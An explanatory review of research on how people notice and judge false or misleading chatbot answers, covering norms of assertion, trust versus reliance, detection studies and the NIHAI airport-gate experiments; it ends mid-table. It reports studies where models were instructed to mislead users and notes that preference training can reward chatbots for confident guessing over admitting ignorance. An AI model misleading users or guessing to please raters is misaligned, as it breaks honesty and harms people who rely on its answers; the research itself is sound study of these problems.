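# How people judge false or misleading statements by AI chatbots, and what changes their judgement

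## False statements by chatbots and how people's judgements of them are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. Chatbots answer questions in fluent prose, but some of their answers are false. Specialists use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people respond to such statements, as do experimental philosophers, who test claims about ordinary concepts by questioning ordinary people.

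If a traveller asks an airline's chatbot which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and it answers "Gate 42" when the flight leaves from gate 17, the answer is a false statement, whatever the reason for it. Small changes to this example would make the answer something other than a false statement.

### Falsehoods, lucky guesses, misleading truths and lies

Suppose the chatbot has no gate data but answers 42 anyway, and the flight does leave from gate 42. The traveller catches the plane, but the statement is true only by luck, and the same procedure would send most other travellers to the wrong gate.

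Now suppose the chatbot has access to a notice that moves today's flight to gate 17, but it answers, "Flights to Paris normally leave from gate 42." The answer is true, but the traveller still goes to the wrong gate. The answer is misleading because it leaves the hearer with a false impression, which a statement can do even if each part of it is true. When a speaker uses a true statement to mislead on purpose, philosophers call the statement a palter. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him the night before.

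On the traditional definition in the same entry, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Some dictionaries and philosophers require that a lie also be false. Others use the word more broadly and count palters as lies. On the traditional definition, a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

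For "Gate 42" to be a lie in this sense, the chatbot would have to believe that the flight leaves from another gate and intend the traveller to think otherwise. Whether a language model can believe or intend anything is in dispute. Experiments don't need to settle this, because they measure whether people attribute beliefs and intentions to the system, which researchers call perceived mind.

The choice of definition also changes the numbers researchers report. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, point out that "deception" by an AI system might mean asserting a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. They fixed one definition, ran 120 conversations with the model GPT-5.5, and had three AI models grade the same transcripts. One grader passed 80% of the transcripts as free of deception, while another passed 95%. Human participants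 who read the word "deceptive" in a questionnaire have even less guidance than these graders about which meaning to use.

### Rules for stating something as fact

People also judge statements against a norm of assertion, a rule for when a speaker may state something as fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the main candidates. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge norm, under which people may assert only what they know. One argument for it is that "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any flat statement, even when the speaker hasn't claimed to know. The truth norm requires only that the statement be true. A third family of norms requires good reasons, so a well-supported statement can be proper even if it turns out to be false. Whether the answer "Gate 42" is proper therefore depends on which norm is applied.

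| How the answer came about | Truth norm | Good-reasons norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess, and wrong | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Good grounds, but wrong today | Broken | Met | Broken |
| A guess that happens to be right | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Knowledge of the right gate | Met | Met | Met |

The two middle rows are the most useful in experiments because they cover statements that are true or well grounded, but not both. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants that used these four cases, with either an airport employee or a chatbot as the speaker. It found that people were stricter with the chatbot. A norm violation here means any statement that breaks the rule in force, so even a true statement can be a violation if it was a lucky guess.

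Some philosophers think that no single rule for making statements fits every conversation. Sanford Goldberg argues that the grounds a speaker needs for a statement depend on what each party can reasonably think the other expects, given their interests and the quality of the information available. If ordinary people think this way, the standard they hold a chatbot to may depend on the setting in which it answers.

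### From noticing to relying

The traveller can respond to the wrong gate in five steps. First, the traveller notices the error, perhaps because a departure board shows gate 17. Second, they apply a standard, deciding whether the chatbot should have answered only if it had live data or whether the usual gate was good enough. Third, they classify the answer as a lie, a mistake or a malfunction. Fourth, they assign blame, which could fall on the chatbot, the airline, the company that built the model, or the traveller, who could have looked at the board. Finally, they decide whether to rely on the chatbot next time.

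A result about one step in judging a chatbot's error is weak evidence about the next, because people skip steps. A traveller who doesn't notice the error has nothing to classify and carries on as before. One who notices and is annoyed may still use the chatbot the next day because the queue at the counter is long.

A moderator is a circumstance that makes an effect stronger or weaker. If being told the wrong gate puts travellers off the chatbot more when they have ten minutes to spare than when they have three hours, the stakes moderate the effect. A mediator is a step through which an effect works. If travellers stop using the chatbot because they come to believe that it concealed the gate change, that belief is the mediator. The belief depends on perceived mind, since concealing something requires intentions.

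Moderators are easier to test than mediators, because a researcher can assign participants at random to the short or the long wait. A mediator is a mental state, which the researcher usually has to measure. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision before and after talking to a chatbot, and the study measured reliance by how far they moved away from the experts' view. Among the kinds of trust analysed, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted that shift (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040). This supports the link between trust and reliance, but a full case for mediation also needs evidence that the chatbot's manner changed the trust. Because researchers can't assign trust at random, people who already found the chatbot competent may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

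### Research methods

Much of the evidence on standards, lying and blame comes from vignette studies, in which participants judge a short written scenario whose details the researcher varies. For example, one group reads that the chatbot guessed the gate and another reads that it used yesterday's schedule, while everything else stays the same. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), itself a vignette experiment, gives the usual reasons for the method: researchers can combine many factors systematically and study situations too complicated or unethical to stage.

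Vignettes are less realistic than actual use. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) warn that participants in experiments on technologies that do not exist yet may fail to simulate how real users would behave. People predict their own feelings badly even in situations they know well. This is less of a concern for chatbots, which many participants use every week, than for driverless cars in 2016, but it still applies when a vignette describes a system or a crisis that the participant has never encountered. Vignettes also usually tell participants that the answer was false, so they can't show whether participants would have noticed the error themselves, which matters particularly for chatbots. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) places vignette-like scenarios inside an interactive dialogue, which keeps some of the control of a vignette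 and adds some of the flow of a conversation.

In live chats with planted errors, participants have to notice the errors themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an "advisor", which was in fact the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four chats, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each chat, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth chat, the model always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

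In this study's first experiment, the 123 students also filled in a survey, so their judgements of the chatbot can be compared with whether they adopted its answers. Students who had met the always-wrong advisor knew that it was often wrong, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the always-right one. They could not tell why it was wrong, and rated accidental error (5.7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely, although the model had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Even so, 61% of them adopted its answer in the last chat, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

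That last figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary chatbot error. The final question was one the student had felt least sure about, and the model was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong gate seldom argues for it. GPT-4.5 is also an older model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The pattern across the three measures is more useful than any single percentage.

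In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people set up a Windows computer, believing that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks and bad advice for the last two, such as using passwords of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The researchers logged every action on the computer so they could compare what people did with what they later reported. The sample was small, and participants had no internet access, so they couldn't check suspicious advice with a quick search as they might at home.

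Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they preserve what users say next and reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. In these records, a user who reads "Gate 42", checks the departure board and closes the app looks the same as one who simply believed the answer.

Interviews can recover some of those beliefs. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud as they compared explanations of electrical engineering, some of them incorrect, from people and from AI. They trusted teaching assistants more but turned to AI more often, because it was available at night and nobody would judge them for asking. One participant said: "I know AI hallucinates and makes mistakes, but I can check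 it privately". A questionnaire might never have offered that reason as an option. Eight volunteers from one field cannot show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' accounts of their habits rather than observing them.

Some experiments pay a bonus that participants lose if they follow a false answer. This gives participants a reason to be careful, but the payment scheme can itself affect the result. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the average reliance rate was 0.505 in the baseline group and 0.130 in a group with a standing bonus for solving tasks oneself. Some participants chose to solve a task themselves, then submitted the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus.

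### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system. Reliance is acting on what the system produces. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of decisions made with AI advice and explained how trust and reliance can differ. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, like a traveller at an airport with no staff in sight.

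Questionnaires make the problem worse when they mix several judgements. Participants in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) rated statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Someone who thinks the chatbot is honest but incompetent could get the same total as someone who thinks it is competent but deceptive. Trust scales can still be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that scores on a three-item scale responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. However, people may not act on that intention, and the review adds that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

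Counting how often people follow the advice is not enough either. If a chatbot gives the right gate 90 times in 100, a traveller who accepts every answer will reach the right gate 90% of the time, which looks like success, but will also have accepted all ten false answers. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure that, a researcher has to know which answers were false and, ideally, what the participant thought before seeing them. Most of the studies in the review record an initial judgement. All but two used novices, and seven simulated the AI, so even the careful measurements come largely from people unlike experienced users and systems unlike current chatbots.

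According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health information from chatbots, many earlier interventions changed either people's trust in a system or their reliance on it without necessarily improving the other, and lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of using it more carefully.

### The NIHAI project

The research programme NIHAI (Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction) aims to find out what rules people expect a chatbot's statements to follow, how they react when a statement breaks them, and whether these expectations and reactions vary across languages and cultures. The team then plans to write guidelines for developers and test them with companies. The programme runs from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Zurich's *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction*. The philosopher Markus Kneer leads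 it from Graz, with Markus Christen in Zurich, Mihaela Constantinescu in Bucharest and Izabela Skoczeń in Kraków.

The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* lists four moderators: context, the system's role, the model's complexity, and the stakes. The mediators are perceived agency, which is how far people see the system as acting on its own account, and the projection of mind onto it. The outcomes are how people evaluate the system and how inclined they are to rely on it. In the airport example, the team could vary whether the chatbot is an official airline assistant or a general one, how advanced it is, and how soon the flight leaves. They could then test whether people who see more of a mind in the chatbot judge its false statement about the gate more harshly.

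Much of that is still only planned. HERA's *NIHAI*, the project page of a European network of humanities funders, lists four papers, one of them from 2026. They cover moral trade-offs by AI and by humans, trust and responsibility, harm to chatbot users, and the concept of fake news. According to the page, studies comparing what influences norms of assertion for chatbots and for human speakers are ongoing, with papers in preparation. The page also says that the project's core method is preregistered vignette studies, whose hypotheses and analyses the researchers fix in advance. Such studies suit questions about standards and blame, but how willing people say they are to rely on a chatbot after reading a scenario is closer to trust than to reliance. Evidence about what people do after a chatbot misleads them, and most of what is known about the four moderators, comes from other groups' experiments,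 many of which used robots, simple classifiers or human advisers instead of chatbots.

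## Whether users notice that a statement is false

Users can disapprove or assign blame only once they suspect that an answer is wrong. Studies that point out the error, as vignette studies usually do, therefore measure a judgement that many users never make.

Records of real conversations give a rough idea of how many chatbot failures pass without comment from users. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 for failures and for the user's skill with AI. They call a failure invisible if the conversation seems to end well even though the answer was inadequate. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the labelling model counted passive acceptance of answers as a sign of low skill.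 The failures also include answers that were unhelpful but not false.

### Telling true answers from false ones

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) directly asked 419 adults in the United States how accurate they thought a chatbot's answers were. The researchers had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, give three answers to each of 54 general questions. One was true, one contained a subtle fabrication (a "minor hallucination") and one contained an obvious fabrication (a "major hallucination"). For example, the three answers about the sun's colour when viewed from space were white, pale violet, and a brilliant neon green long kept secret by space agencies.

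Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

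On average, participants' ratings put the answers in the right order. But even with the warning, they rated the minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned towards believing them. They detected 25% of the minor hallucinations without the warning and 32% with it. For the major ones, the figures were 48% and 57%.

The warning had no significant effect on the ratings of true answers, which suggests that it did not just make people more suspicious in general. But people who had just read it still missed about two thirds of the minor hallucinations.

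Ordinary users probably catch fewer errors than these participants did. The researchers asked participants about accuracy after every answer, and two thirds of the answers were false, so participants had good reason to be on guard. The percentages also come from an old model that the researchers had instructed to make things up. They are best not applied to current chatbots, though later studies with newer models have found the same ranking.

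*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search results help people judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. Its 560 participants each rated nine answers, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. A control group saw only the questions and answers. Another group also saw three fixed Google results for each question. The rest had to run a search themselves, starting from a query already in the search bar, and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone also rated their confidence in their judgement from 1 to 5. These confidence ratings are given here in brackets after the accuracy ratings.

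| Accuracy rating (confidence) | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.98 (3.91) | 3.99 (4.09) | 4.16 (4.32) |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 (3.53) | 3.37 (3.57) | 3.42 (3.73) |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 (3.74) | 2.65 (3.68) | 2.63 (3.90) |

Search results lowered the ratings of false answers by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and who had done the searching made no significant difference. Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the control group did, and they were also the most confident about those answers. For minor hallucinations, no two groups differed reliably in confidence.

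The study reports average ratings rather than detection rates, so its results are not directly comparable with the 25% and 48% from the earlier experiment. Minor hallucinations still scored around 3.4, even though the search results contained a correct answer about nine times in ten. When users had no help, the gap in ratings between true answers and minor hallucinations was 0.32 points, compared with 0.69 in the GPT-3.5 experiment. The gap may be smaller because newer models write more convincing falsehoods, but the instructions for producing the falsehoods also changed between the two studies.

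### Whether people check

People in the own-search group had to search, so their results show how checking can affect judgement, but not how often people choose to check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said that they check results at least some of the time.

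Observed behaviour looks less careful. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, and even there the rates were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The two findings are compatible, because someone who opens one reference in ten still checks "sometimes".

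Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted sources outside the chatbot for all six and 63 did so for none. If people checked because they doubted particular answers, more of them should have checked some answers but not others.

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said that they check a result when it looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The researchers point out that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. A wrong gate number such as "Gate 42" looks just like a correct one, so the traveller has no reason to look at the departure board.

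### The cues people use

In the warning experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 71% of participants cited claims they could not verify as a reason for judging answers to be hallucinations. Logical errors and a lack of common sense were each cited by 58%. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 participants, mostly German and Swiss, about their everyday use of LLMs. Of those who remembered encountering a hallucination, 58% said they had recognised it by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

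Such lists cover only the errors people caught, so they can't show which cues led people to accept the rest. In the survey, 14% of chatbot users were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a statement is true, because language models write false statements as smoothly as true ones. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not the answers were true. People also trusted answers more when they included references, even irrelevant or invented ones, until they looked the references up.

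Detail can mislead in the same way. The true answer about the sun's colour explained that space has no atmosphere to scatter sunlight. The false answer that the sun is pale violet also cited the missing atmosphere, so readers who looked for an explanation found one there too. The false answer that it is neon green was easier to reject because its claim about secretive space agencies went against common sense.

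Prior knowledge is a better cue, but people often ask a chatbot because they lack it. Extra mental effort doesn't make up for this lack. In the search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants who got more enjoyment from thinking hard gave lower ratings to major hallucinations but not to minor ones, although they were more confident in their judgements throughout.

People judge statements much more accurately when they have just seen the evidence. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it, one word at a time. An AI model had written the sentences, and some contained a false detail. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly.

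The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. False words that participants spotted produced stronger responses than true words at around 100 and 200 milliseconds, and researchers usually link these responses to attention. False words that participants missed did not. This suggests that people often miss an error because it never stands out, rather than because they consider it and accept it. However, the sample was small and mostly students, and the recordings cannot show whether the early response causes the detection.

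### Highlighting doubtful passages

A chatbot could itself provide a cue by marking the parts of an answer that are probably wrong. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees. Participants read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43% of the individual claims were false. They judged whether a given statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page. Each participant saw one of five versions of the biographies.

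| Treatment of the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Left as it was | 78% |
| Doubtful passages highlighted | 66% |
| Reliable passages highlighted | 78% |
| Doubtful passages removed | 86% |
| Doubtful passages made vague | 90% |

Highlighting the doubtful passages did not improve judgements. The drop from 78% with plain text to 66% with highlighting was not statistically significant, but highlighting did significantly worse than removing the passages or making them vague. Those two results don't show that people became better at noticing errors, because the false claims were no longer in the text. The highlights were also unusually accurate, because human annotators had checked each fact. An automatic system would mark some true passages and miss some false ones.

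Other studies report side effects from highlighting parts of an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the facts that support an answer sped up checking but tended to make people believe the answer was right.

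*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding the passages a model is unsure about, warns that when those passages are marked, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. Many such methods compare several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer every time, these methods would find no disagreement and leave the error unmarked.

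Users can also misinterpret a confidence level shown for the whole answer. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

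### Noticing and not caring

A user who carries on after a false answer may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and not minded. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, distinguished these possibilities by asking 599 people separately about accuracy and satisfaction. Participants saw true and false answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most also saw a few refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

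Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred falsehoods, because someone who rates an answer 3 out of 5 for accuracy may think it is partly right, and can reasonably prefer that to no answer. The questions were also general, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. Someone who could miss a flight because of a wrong answer might well prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

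Indifference can also cause users to miss errors they could easily have found. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues never check because they use AI only for entertainment, or because checking would take up the time that AI saves them. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

A warning or a search result can help people notice an error, but it does little if they don't mind the error. In the 2024 warning experiment, Nahar and colleagues also let participants like, dislike and share answers. The warning increased dislikes of false answers, but likes and shares of them were about as frequent as without it. Companies also train chatbots on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer a false answer to a refusal, as the 2026 results suggest they may, this training can reward a chatbot for guessing.

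## The standard of truth people expect from a chatbot

A user who notices that an answer is false may still find it acceptable. If an airline changed the gate for a Paris flight five minutes ago, an employee who hasn't heard and names the usual gate gives a false answer, but many passengers would say the employee did nothing wrong. Whether they would say the same of a chatbot depends on the standard they think its statements should meet, known as a norm of assertion.

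### Four candidate norms

Besides the knowledge, truth and good-reasons norms, philosophers have proposed a belief norm, which requires only that the speaker believe the statement. A common version of the good-reasons norm, the justified-belief norm, requires the speaker to believe the statement for good reasons. The truth and knowledge norms are factive, meaning they rule out every false statement, however good the speaker's reasons.

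The philosopher John Turri used a story about a watch collector to find out which norm people apply. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is nearly always right. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which wrongly lists one. If Maria says yes, she says something false that she believes for good reasons. That answer would meet the belief and justified-belief norms but break the truth and knowledge norms.

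Chatbots make justified but false statements when they repeat an outdated official page. The choice between norms matters most for these errors, because they meet the justified-belief norm but break the truth and knowledge norms, while a wrong guess breaks all three.

### How people judge human speakers

*Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) reviews a 2013 experiment by Turri about a woman named Maria, whose inventory says she has a certain watch. When the inventory was wrong, more than 80% of participants said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. When it was right, only 3% said so. Turri concluded that ordinary people apply a factive norm, which means that people should assert only what is true. He later argued that this norm is the knowledge norm, which means that people should assert only what they know.

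Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, suspected that the word "should" had affected the answers, since people are allowed to do many things they have no duty to do. In his first experiment, 337 people in the United States read about June, who looks at a station clock and concludes that it is 5.30. In one version the clock works. In the other two it stopped weeks ago, and the real time happens to be 5.30 in one and is 4.18 in the other.

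When a stopped clock showed 5.30 but the time was 4.18, 65% of participants said that June should say it was 5.30. When the question used "permitted" or "appropriate" instead of "should", 85% accepted the statement, although only 1% thought it was true and 24% thought she knew it. When the stopped clock happened to be right, 93% said it was permitted or appropriate for her to give the time, but only 34% thought she knew it. A rule that people should say only what is true can't explain why participants accepted "5.30" at 4.18, and a rule that people should say only what they know can't explain either result.

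In another of Kneer's experiments, 297 people rated a similar story on seven-point scales. He tested whether judgements of knowledge, truth, justification or freedom from reproach explained why people found some versions of the statement more acceptable than others. Only justification was a significant mediator.

His last experiment, with 149 participants, resembles the later airport study with chatbots. A woman at JFK airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. In one version, he has read this on the departures monitor, and 93% found his answer acceptable. In the other, he can't find the flight on the monitor and answers on a hunch. Only 16% found that acceptable, although 85% agreed that he believed what he said. Kneer concluded that the justified-belief norm fits people's judgements best, but added that researchers still had to test it in a wide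 range of contexts.

In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri replied that Kneer had offered unequal answer options. Participants chose between "yes" and "no" when asked what a speaker should say, but between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked about knowledge. Turri argued that plain options let people answer from the speaker's point of view, while contrasting options like the second pair make them consider the facts.

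To test this, Turri recruited 201 people and reused one of Kneer's stories, in which Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car. Some participants read that Jill had replaced it with a German one without Bob's knowledge. Turri gave each participant the same type of option for both questions. The table covers those who read that Bob was wrong.

| Answer options | Bob should say that Jill drives an American car | Bob knows that she does |
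|---|---|---|
| Plain ("should" or "should not"; "knows" or "doesn't know") | 93% | 60% |
| Contrasting ("actually should" or "only thinks he should"; "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows") | 22% | 2% |

Comparing the plain answers about speaking with the contrasting answers about knowledge gives a gap of 91 points. When both questions offered the same kind of options, the gap was 33 or 20 points. Turri regards knowledge as a central norm that tolerates exceptions. People should give to charity, for example, but a day without giving doesn't necessarily break that rule.

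Turri's reply weakens Kneer's evidence on what people *should* say, but it did not test "permitted" or "appropriate", the words that gave Kneer his clearest results. Turri accepts that the rules for what people may say could differ from those for what they should say. His contrasting answer options may also push answers too far in the opposite direction, because "only thinks he should" aptly describes anyone who acts on a mistake.

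Graham argues that "should" can refer to a rule or to the best way of reaching a goal, as when someone who wants to get fit should go to the gym. In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) investigated which meaning participants had in mind. They reran the watch experiment, and 180 of 202 people again said that Maria should not give the false answer. They then asked these 180 people why. Half could pick several reasons, and 91% of this group picked that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10% picked that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to choose between two answers, and 64% chose that she would fail in her intention without necessarily breaking a rule.

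Marsili and Wiegmann also put the question in the past tense, because advice about how to reach a goal is pointless once Maria has spoken. This reversed the result, with 77.5% of 200 participants defending her false answer.

Defenders of factive norms can reply that people confuse what is permissible with what is excusable. Turri had shown that they sometimes do. In one of his stories, a driver is speeding because a mechanic's error has left her speedometer showing the legal limit. About half the participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect, but when they could say that she had broken the rule inadvertently, well over 90% agreed that she had broken it. Marsili and Wiegmann gave the same option to the people who had defended Maria's answer, and 139 of 155 still said that she had broken no rule. In a further version that avoided the word "rules", 26% of those who had found her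 answer permissible chose the option that excused her.

Graham concludes that people regard knowledge as the ideal but permit statements that rest on good reasons. This view fits most of the results on both sides. It also explains why people challenge statements by asking "How do you know?", a practice used to argue for the knowledge norm. Graham points out that a listener who has heard excellent reasons doesn't normally go on to ask, "But how do you *know*?"

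People may judge a speaker's reasons partly by whether the statement turns out to be true. In Turri's *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), participants' views of whether a statement was justified changed when it was false rather than true, even though everything else stayed the same. A false statement may therefore seem less well founded than it was, so people who apply a justified-belief norm may still judge errors harshly.

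### The airport-gate study

Kneer's NIHAI project examined the same question for chatbots in its preliminary study. According to the University of Graz, most participants disliked it when an airport employee guessed the gate, even if the guess was right. They counted the answer as successful communication if the employee knew the gate, or had good reason to give the usual gate but was wrong. This agrees with Kneer's earlier findings about human speakers. When a chatbot answered, however, participants accepted only completely correct information as successful.

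*Norms in Human-AI Assertion* (Instituto de Filosofia da Universidade do Porto, 2025), the abstract of a talk by Kneer, similarly concludes that people hold one another to a justification norm and chatbots to "a more stringent norm". Neither account gives percentages, so readers cannot tell whether most participants or only a sizeable minority applied a different standard to the chatbot. HERA lists the project's papers comparing chatbots with human speakers as still in preparation.

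It is also unclear which stricter norm participants applied. A chatbot's lucky guess would satisfy a truth norm but not a knowledge norm. The university describes how participants judged the employee's lucky guesses, but not the chatbot's. It also describes the usual-gate answer once as one that "could be wrong" and once as one that was wrong. If participants read only that it could be wrong, some may have objected to the chatbot's failure to mention its doubts rather than to a false statement.

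The word "successful" is also a problem, because it is closer to the goal-related meaning of "should" than to permission. A passenger sent to the wrong gate might say the communication failed without thinking the chatbot had broken any rule. If participants answered the same question about the chatbot and the employee, this would not explain why they were more lenient with the employee. But the wording leaves open whether they thought the chatbot had done something wrong or had just been unhelpful.

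Participants may have applied the same norm to both speakers but expected better evidence from the chatbot. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure* (2026), an experiment on human assertion, found that listeners' expectations about a speaker's evidence depended on the context, and that they expected speakers to say they were relying on a report if their evidence was less direct than the context suggested. People may assume that an airline's chatbot can see live flight data, but forgive an employee for relying on memory. If so, under a justified-belief norm, knowing the usual gate would justify the employee's answer but not the chatbot's. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that the employee and the chatbot had both seen only last week's schedule.

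### Double standards in other experiments

People also judge machines and humans differently in other experiments, though these concern fairness rather than truth. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 with someone who has no say. Half judged splits made by a person, and the others judged splits made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they believed others would find appropriate.

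Both groups rated an equal split highest, but participants rated 8 of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them, by up to 0.21 points on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was larger for splits that favoured the person who had delegated the decision. People had the same ideal for both but were less tolerant when the model fell short of it, which resembles the pattern in the gate study.

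However, the model also scored 0.20 points lower for the equal split, which participants thought was the best choice. Some of the difference may reflect disapproval of leaving the decision to a machine. The gate study needs the same check. If participants also rated the chatbot lower when it gave the right gate, their lower rating of its false answer would be weak evidence that they hold chatbots to a stricter norm.

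In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject an offer when doing so left both sides with nothing. They found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was statistically reliable only for generous offers of 6 or more out of 10. When the model rejected an offer on someone's behalf, participants judged it no differently from a person.

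*The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (Kneer and Viehoff, 2025) found that people hold AI systems and humans to different ideals. According to HERA's summary, participants facing hard moral trade-offs were more likely to want the fair option from an AI system than from a human, even if it brought less overall benefit. The summary doesn't say how large the difference was. The standard for AI isn't simply stricter, because participants wanted more fairness from it but accepted less benefit.

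People look more lenient in a small study of actual use. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues observed 23 regular users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in an Amazon laboratory in 2019. They sorted Alexa's failures using four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers follow. Under the maxim of Quality, speakers should avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, which is close to the justified-belief norm. Users rated Alexa's responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

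| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | Possible breaches by Alexa | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | 7 | 4.71 |
| Quantity | Say as much as necessary, and no more | 135 | 4.15 |
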